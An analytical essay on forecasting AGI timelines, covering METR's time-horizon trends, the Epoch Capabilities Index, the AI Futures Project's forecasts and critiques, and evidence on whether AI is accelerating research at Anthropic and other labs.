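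The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the time the model spends on it. Models usually finish several times faster than a human would. METR's idea of a long task is work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel.

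### The trend since 2019

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts.

| Models released | Time for the 50% horizon to double |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

The speed-up was hard to see as it happened. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. He had thought models could reach an eight-hour horizon by that summer, but they had not. The later estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024 is faster partly because it uses new tasks; the old set gave 109 days for the same period. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written soon after the January update, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months, or 105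 days, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

The scale may account for some of the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, whose horizon METR now puts at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of about an hour. But the pace did not drop after that. Over the next year the horizon doubled 3.6 times, reaching about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6.

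The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update for which METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. On these figures, that slowdown had not started by autumn 2026.

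### How much the date depends on the doubling time

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, a little above the estimate for Opus 4.6. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 7.

| Doubling time | Working month reached | Working year reached |
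|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 105 days | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working month in about 12 months if the length of task it can handle doubles every 105 days, and in about 24 months if it doubles every seven months. The two estimates differ more for longer tasks, and for tasks that take a working year they are more than two years apart.

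The autumn figures do not yet show which of these rates is right. Starting from 16 hours in March, a doubling time of 105 days gives about 53 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of seven months gives about 29. A 40-hour working week falls between the two estimates. METR measured GPT-6 Astra on a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough in any case.

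An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon in March was half as long, every date in the table moves later by one doubling time, which is three and a half months at the faster pace.

### The error bars on long tasks

The estimates have become less certain as models have improved, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the better models. In January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had human timings. The lengths of the others were estimates, and Faisal reports that most task lengths in the new set are also estimates.

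In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, slightly above the trend since 2019. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she still concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she had been too conservative. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is about one year of progress at the faster pace and two years at the slower.

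The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analyst could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

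### Tasks that are too tidy

METR's tasks are also easier to specify and score than most work. Its FAQ lists reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. The people METR times are new to each task, so an employee who knows the project would be faster. The tasks come mainly from software and related fields. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

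One reply is that such problems lower the level of the trend but not its slope. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. If the horizon for some kind of work is k times shorter but doubles at the same rate, it reaches any given length log₂(k) doublings later. A horizon 100 times shorter would therefore be less than two years behind if it doubled every 105 days, or nearly four years behind if it doubled every seven months.

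This reply fails if models improve more slowly at messy work, and nobody has good long-run data on that. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. There has been some progress. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. But nobody can estimate a doubling time from a handful of tasks and a few verbal grades.

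OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides another check by measuring how well the company's agents do its internal research work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. That suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours or a little less, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Success rates varied widely by type of task, with the agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but only about a quarter of the complex coding tasks for running models.

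In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's work with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

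If both kinds of horizon grow at the same rate, a 33- to 41-fold gap amounts to a delay of about a year and a half at 105 days per doubling. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If so, the delay will keep growing. This is the best evidence that the extrapolated growth rate is wrong for real work, but it covers one company over four months. The 80% level is also a harsh standard for such data. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers give an agent are impossible, perhaps because the underlying idea does not work, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Naam responds to this objection in an addendum. The objection has less force against the comparison at 50%, where the gap is still more than tenfold.

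### How often the model has to succeed

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. In a 2025 essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into a horizon at any other success rate. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon:

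P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at a success rate p is h × log₂(1/p). At 80%, this is 0.32h. The model applies LeCun's argument about compounding error to minutes of work instead of tokens.

METR measured a much larger gap for Opus 4.6. Its first estimates, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 14, compared with about 6 for GPT-4. The two Opus estimates fix the steepness of METR's curve at β = 0.53, and the two models can then be extended to higher success rates.

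| Required success rate | Horizon on Ord's model | Horizon on METR's curve for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 4.7 hours | 63 minutes |
| 90% | 2.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 13 minutes | 9 seconds |

The last row is only an illustration, because METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short. But the two curves imply different patterns of failure. On Ord's model, the agent is about equally reliable at everything, and task length explains its failures. On METR's flatter curve, the agent fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones, so task length explains much less.

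Results for an earlier model, GPT-5, also point to unevenness. On tasks close to the length of its horizon, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only one task in 64. An employer could work with this unreliability by learning which tasks to hand over, but it is a bigger problem for a claim of AGI, because an AGI would have to be able to do nearly all of them.

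Some of the gap between Opus's 50% and 80% horizons may be noise. METR's 50% figure fell to about 12 hours after it corrected a statistical mistake in March. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the model's 80% horizon was close to the earlier trend while its 50% horizon had jumped, and one reported that some METR staff suspected a measurement error. If the ratio of 14 is accurate, the 80% horizon is 3.8 doublings behind the 50% horizon, or about 13 months at the faster pace, compared with 6 months on Ord's model.

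### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more than software. Benchmarks are hard to combine because the old ones are too easy for new AI systems and the new ones are too hard for old systems. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that gives each system a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best predict the results. It can then compare two systems tested on different benchmarks by using the results of other systems tested on both.

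In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of the earlier trend, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. *METR Time Horizons* points out that the index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. This makes it less likely that the faster growth in time horizons is a quirk of METR's tasks, though both measures depend mostly on work with checkable answers.

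The index rises in roughly a straight line while METR's plot shows exponential growth, but both describe much the same progress, with the time horizon doubling for about every four points on the index. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither scale has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. The charts therefore can't show whether AI ability itself is growing exponentially. A forecaster can still use a trend to predict next year's score, but predicting AGI also requires deciding which score would count as AGI, and the index doesn't specify one.

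### From a trend to a forecast

The AI Futures Project has tried to fill this gap for one milestone on the way to AGI, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Such a system could still be worse than people at most other work.

The AI Futures Model, published around the end of 2025, projects growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, scaled up to account for better algorithms. A forecaster chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute would produce it. In the model, effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the research. Each forecaster enters a range of values for every uncertain quantity, which gives a range of dates, and can adjust the result for anything the model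 leaves out.

The choice of horizon is largely guesswork. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four. Going from an 80% horizon of about an hour to a working year takes 11 doublings, which at four months each would end in the autumn of 2029, later than his median of mid 2028. Most of the difference has to come from his expectation that later doublings will be shorter.

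### titotal's critique

The team had already drawn criticism for that expectation. In June 2025 a writer called titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the models behind the *AI 2027* scenario gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which never exceeds 10D. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its length today. A starting horizon a thousand times shorter adds ten doublings. That would delay a milestone by 45 months if every doubling took four and a half months, but on this curve it delays a milestone originally ten doublings away by only about ten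 months. titotal objected that the assumption largely fixed the answer in advance, had little support from theory and fit past data poorly. He also found places where the code did not match the team's description of it.

The team had an argument for a curve of this general kind. An AI that matches skilled humans at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. This is a good reason to expect doubling times to shorten eventually, but it doesn't establish when or by how much. METR tested the idea on models released up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of titotal's criticisms and corrected the model before the team replaced it.

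By August 2026 the team had stopped relying on time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. It added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and give a date of May 2028.

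This method does not depend on an unknown endpoint, but its starting point is uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, and starting there would move the date to 2030. Starting from 4, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff, would bring it forward to autumn 2027. Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the methods are not fully independent, because the same three people chose the inputs and coding agents account for much of the recent growth in both uplift and revenue.

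### How the team's dates moved

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and 2027 was only the most likely single year. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030". The dates then moved earlier again. The team's 2026 posts give these medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Not given |
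| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Not given |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo's forecasts of 2028 in April 2025 and mid-2028 in April 2026 are for different milestones, so their similarity doesn't mean he returned to his original view. The first was for AGI and the second for an Automated Coder, which he expects to come earlier. In their 2026 posts, the team uses "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), and in April they brought that date forward by about a year and a half. The August dates assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible, so a pause or strict regulation would push them back.

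Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the April change partly to new models that had kept to the fast trend and to METR's revised task set. By August they judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They issued another forecast in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier in eight months. A shift that large in so short a time means the trend does not fix the date precisely, even if new evidence justified the revision. Forecasts within the team differ by even more. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland, who had the same data and helped build the same model, did not reach 90% until October 2070.

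## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Human researchers did nearly all the work behind the trends that forecasters extend. If AI does a growing share of that work, those trends understate future progress. A milestone four years away at the old pace would be two years away at a steady double pace, and about 15 months away if the doubled pace itself doubled every year. Many technical objections to near-term AGI also assume that people will have to fix AI's remaining faults at roughly their usual speed.

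In recursive self-improvement, AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI, with little human help. The evidence from autumn 2026 concerns an earlier stage, in which AI helps human researchers work faster. Forecasters disagree about how much AI helps researchers and how soon it could replace them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark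 scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the best score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before then.

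| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making nearly two years' worth of progress in one. The lower figure for all developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the pooled figure is misleading. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, so these benchmarks measure the newest models poorly.

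Much of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump, with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models, and no lasting change of pace. The difference matters for forecasts because a single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same few months, whereas a doubled pace halves the time to all of them.

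A faster trend doesn't show that AI is the cause, either. Epoch AI had earlier found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This new method could have sped up progress without AI helping with the research.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

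Readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

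METR's access still makes its judgment worth more than an outsider's guess. METR also found that Anthropic had described its own position too cautiously. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators behind it. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

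Salesmanship is a poor explanation for METR's result. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a motive to make its progress look fast, but its August statement was at the low end of what its private figures supported.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's assessment was that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". METR (2026) separately evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. It found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

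### From double the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Her argument begins with effective compute, the product of training compute and software efficiency. Call the usual growth rate of training compute c and that of software efficiency s. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, software has to supply all of the increase, so its growth must rise by a factor of

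2 + c/s

This is 3 if software and compute previously grew equally fast, and 2.5 if software grew twice as fast as compute. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the total speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Cotra therefore put the present speed-up of researchers at about tenfold, but stressed that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. She compared this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

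Anthropic's staff had reported a similar figure, about twelvefold, in informal polls. Cotra found the match striking, but it is weak support because her own estimate has wide error bars and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

A tenfold speed-up would surprise even people who take the feedback seriously. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines what such a number means. A fourfold "serial labor acceleration" means that the company would find its AI exactly as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, but without AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay, thought fourfold very unlikely at the time and said that believing it would radically shorten his timelines. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress in 2026 by a factor of only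 1.15 to 1.3.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward sharply. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest on the team, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that every forecaster on the team now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that companies do not deliberately slow down, although in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down.

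The team first worked out how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. A simple version of the calculation credits AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure of 1.9, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The team then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
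| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid 2028 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

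The methods give fairly similar results, but most of them rely on METR's assessment, Anthropic's own figures, or both. An error in the estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic would affect most of the table.

The February 2027 date comes from the team's most elaborate method, which uses the AI Futures Model to produce thousands of possible futures from different assumptions and discards those that do not match METR's result. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Raising a 4% chance to 50% takes evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it is not. METR's public estimate is hardly that strong by itself, since it is compatible with a total speed-up of only 1.3. The team has replied that the August model was wrong, and has begun looking for the fault. That is probably correct,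 but having misjudged the three months after August, the model is an unreliable basis for forecasting the next three. The simpler extrapolations, which mostly point to the second half of 2027, are the more reliable part of the forecast.

OpenAI has a later target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would work under human supervision, so it could fall short of SAR. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

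### Extra computing power as a rival explanation

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but by 22 November he had changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that people had moved their forecasts too far and too quickly.

One of his objections concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but its public findings don't rule out faster growth in *experimental* compute. Tadepalli used a model of Greenblatt's in which

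software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Doubling experimental compute multiplies software progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. On Tadepalli's figures, this makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gives researchers no help. He thought Anthropic had almost certainly expanded its experiments, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips.

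Six days later, Tadepalli (2026) concluded in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the extra compute would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This could happen if labour and experimental compute both grew by the same factor. Given the exponents, labour would then account for 55% of the joint effect, and AI's share would be 55% of the 80% that METR credits to it, or 44%.

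Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no data on how the company used its chips. METR did see internal data, and it may have allowed for the extra compute in the part of its reasoning that Anthropic redacted. AI would also have set off the acceleration if Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. But the acceleration would then depend on the supply of chips, which companies cannot increase as easily as they can run more copies of a model.

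That dependence affects whether the acceleration can sustain itself. Let R be all the research done so far, and suppose the quality of AI software is R^r, where r measures how strongly research improves software. If AI does the research in proportion to the quality of its software, then software quality has a growth rate of r × R^(r−1). This rate keeps rising if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. With a fixed stock of chips for experiments, Greenblatt's exponents raise the threshold from 1 to 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Davidson's date in the table above assumes that r is high enough for software alone to keep accelerating. A year of faster progress on benchmarks cannot establish that, since a one-off gain from better tools would look much the same over a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams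 Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Whether researchers are really ten times faster

Tadepalli also doubts the self-reports. In the polls at Anthropic, staff clicked emoji on Slack to show how much the latest model had sped up their own work. Tadepalli's first explainer had used a sevenfold speed-up to account for METR's result. He later calculated that, if the speed-up were that large, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best AI. He suspected that the researchers themselves would reject both claims.

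His figures fit a rule that making every researcher s times faster has the same effect as having s² times as many researchers, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and have to coordinate. The same rule and Greenblatt's exponents give the equivalent increase in researchers for other speed-ups.

| Speed-up of researchers | Staff the company would give up to keep its AI | Experimental compute it would give up | Software progress |
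|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 41% | 27% | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 75% | 57% | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | 94% | 82% | 2.1 times |
| 7 times | 98% | 91% | 2.9 times |
| 12 times | 99% | 95% | 3.9 times |

OpenAI put almost exactly this question to its own researchers in a study it published on 18 November. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10–12%.

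This is better evidence than an emoji poll, because respondents had to weigh AI against something they value. But the survey understates the total speed-up, which favours the sceptics. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was already a capable programmer, and the survey measured only a year's improvement in AI, leaving out the help researchers were getting before it. If GPT-5.2 had made them one and a half times as fast as they were with no AI, the total speed-up would be 1.5 × 1.3, or about 2. Tadepalli agrees that the true figure is higher than 1.3, though not by much.

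Other estimates fall between the OpenAI survey and the Slack polls:

- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. From the same figure, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.
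- In a spring survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made the work three times faster but only 1.4 to 2 times more valuable. Much of what people do faster is work they would not otherwise have bothered with, so a poll about speed is likely to give a higher number than one about value.
- OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen reported. A company would not spend that much on a tool of little use, though these are the extreme cases.

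METR has its own reasons to distrust self-reports. In May it objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions (METR, 2026). In its own trials with software developers, METR found self-reported estimates quite unreliable (METR, 2026).

A twofold or threefold speed-up fits this evidence better than a tenfold one. In Greenblatt's model, where software makes up about two-thirds of overall progress, AI would raise the total pace by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is less than the 1.7 behind the AI Futures forecast but close to METR's figure for all developers, and still enough that older trends would understate the pace of progress. These estimates are uncertain mainly because most come from people who did not have the unreleased models that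 Anthropic's staff were using in October.

### Google DeepMind's return

If AI's help with research were decisive, the company with the best internal models should increase its lead. For this reason, Tadepalli had thought that Google DeepMind was out of the race. Six months earlier, its leading public model was far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but by November its new Gemini models were roughly level with theirs. He also found that DeepMind's own data on automated research were closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic.

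This counts against the idea that one company's lead will keep growing until nobody can catch up. It is weaker evidence on whether AI speeds up research, because DeepMind's researchers use AI too, and a company that is behind can copy ideas or buy more chips. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still lag in unreleased models. Even so, a year at twice the normal pace should have gained Anthropic about a year on any rival still moving at the normal pace, and the public models show no such lead. Either the rivals sped up as well, or Anthropic's advantage is in models that outsiders cannot test, or the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

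### What agents achieve without human help

Self-reports matter less where someone can inspect what AI agents produce on their own, and the results so far are uneven. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents handled most checks on training runs but failed at about three-quarters of the complex coding tasks for running models. These figures show where agents still need people, but not how much time the agents save. METR's November tests, which bear more directly on judgment, had models design evaluations, and METR's staff had no use for any of them. One kind of task can't show how agents would manage a whole research programme, but models regularly designing evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use would be stronger evidence for SAR in 2027 than another year of rising benchmark scores.

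Neither result contradicts METR's assessment of Anthropic. An agent that writes and runs all the code for an experiment can save a researcher weeks even if it never produces a good idea. But the failures make the largest self-reports harder to believe. If AI makes a researcher's whole job twelve times faster, everything AI cannot speed up must previously have taken at most a twelfth of the working day, or 40 minutes out of eight hours. Choosing problems, interpreting results and checking the agents' work would all have to fit into that time.

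### From AI research to every other field

Even if SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI would still require AI to beat top experts in virtually every kind of cognitive work. Tadepalli considers this the main disagreement between people with short and long timelines, and METR's assessment has no bearing on it. In the AI Futures Model, faster AI research eventually reaches TED-AI. Sceptics expect the obstacle to be in fields outside AI research where data is hard to collect.

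The team's probabilities leave little time for such obstacles. A forecaster who gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving before 2028, and TED-AI a 35% chance by the same date, expects TED-AI to follow within months in half of the cases where SAR arrives. With a 65% chance for TED-AI, she would expect this in more than nine cases out of ten.

The argument for such a quick succession is that automated researchers would look for ways to learn from far fewer examples and might find them sooner than humans would. Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in November for similar reasons. But reinforcement learning is hard to use where nobody can define success precisely or confirm it quickly, as MIT Technology Review noted in an article summarised by Newsroom America. Choosing a new research direction is one such task. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the magazine that he was not surprised to see models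 fall short on open-ended tasks.

If SAR arrived in mid-2027, it would have about six months to produce TED-AI before the end of the year. An AI that had to learn from the outcomes of its own decisions could not finish even one year-long project in that time, so TED-AI would have to acquire the judgment of a senior manager or a trial lawyer from existing records, simulations, or very little experience. Automated researchers might discover how to do that, but faster progress on benchmarks with checkable answers is weak evidence that they would do it within six months.

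## AI in paid work and in the wider economy

AI has so far had very little visible effect on jobs, wages and output, though some effect might be expected by now if it will soon do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people. Sceptics make two main arguments from this. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very powerful technologies take decades to change an economy. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, argues that AI brings in far too little money to be close to replacing office workers, and that its growth will slow.

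### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology. By this they mean it is comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect it to matter a great deal. They separate invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products that apply those methods) and adoption (people and organisations choosing to use the products and changing how they work). In slides of the same title, Narayanan used programming as an example. The language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and early adoption is when individuals start making simple apps with it.

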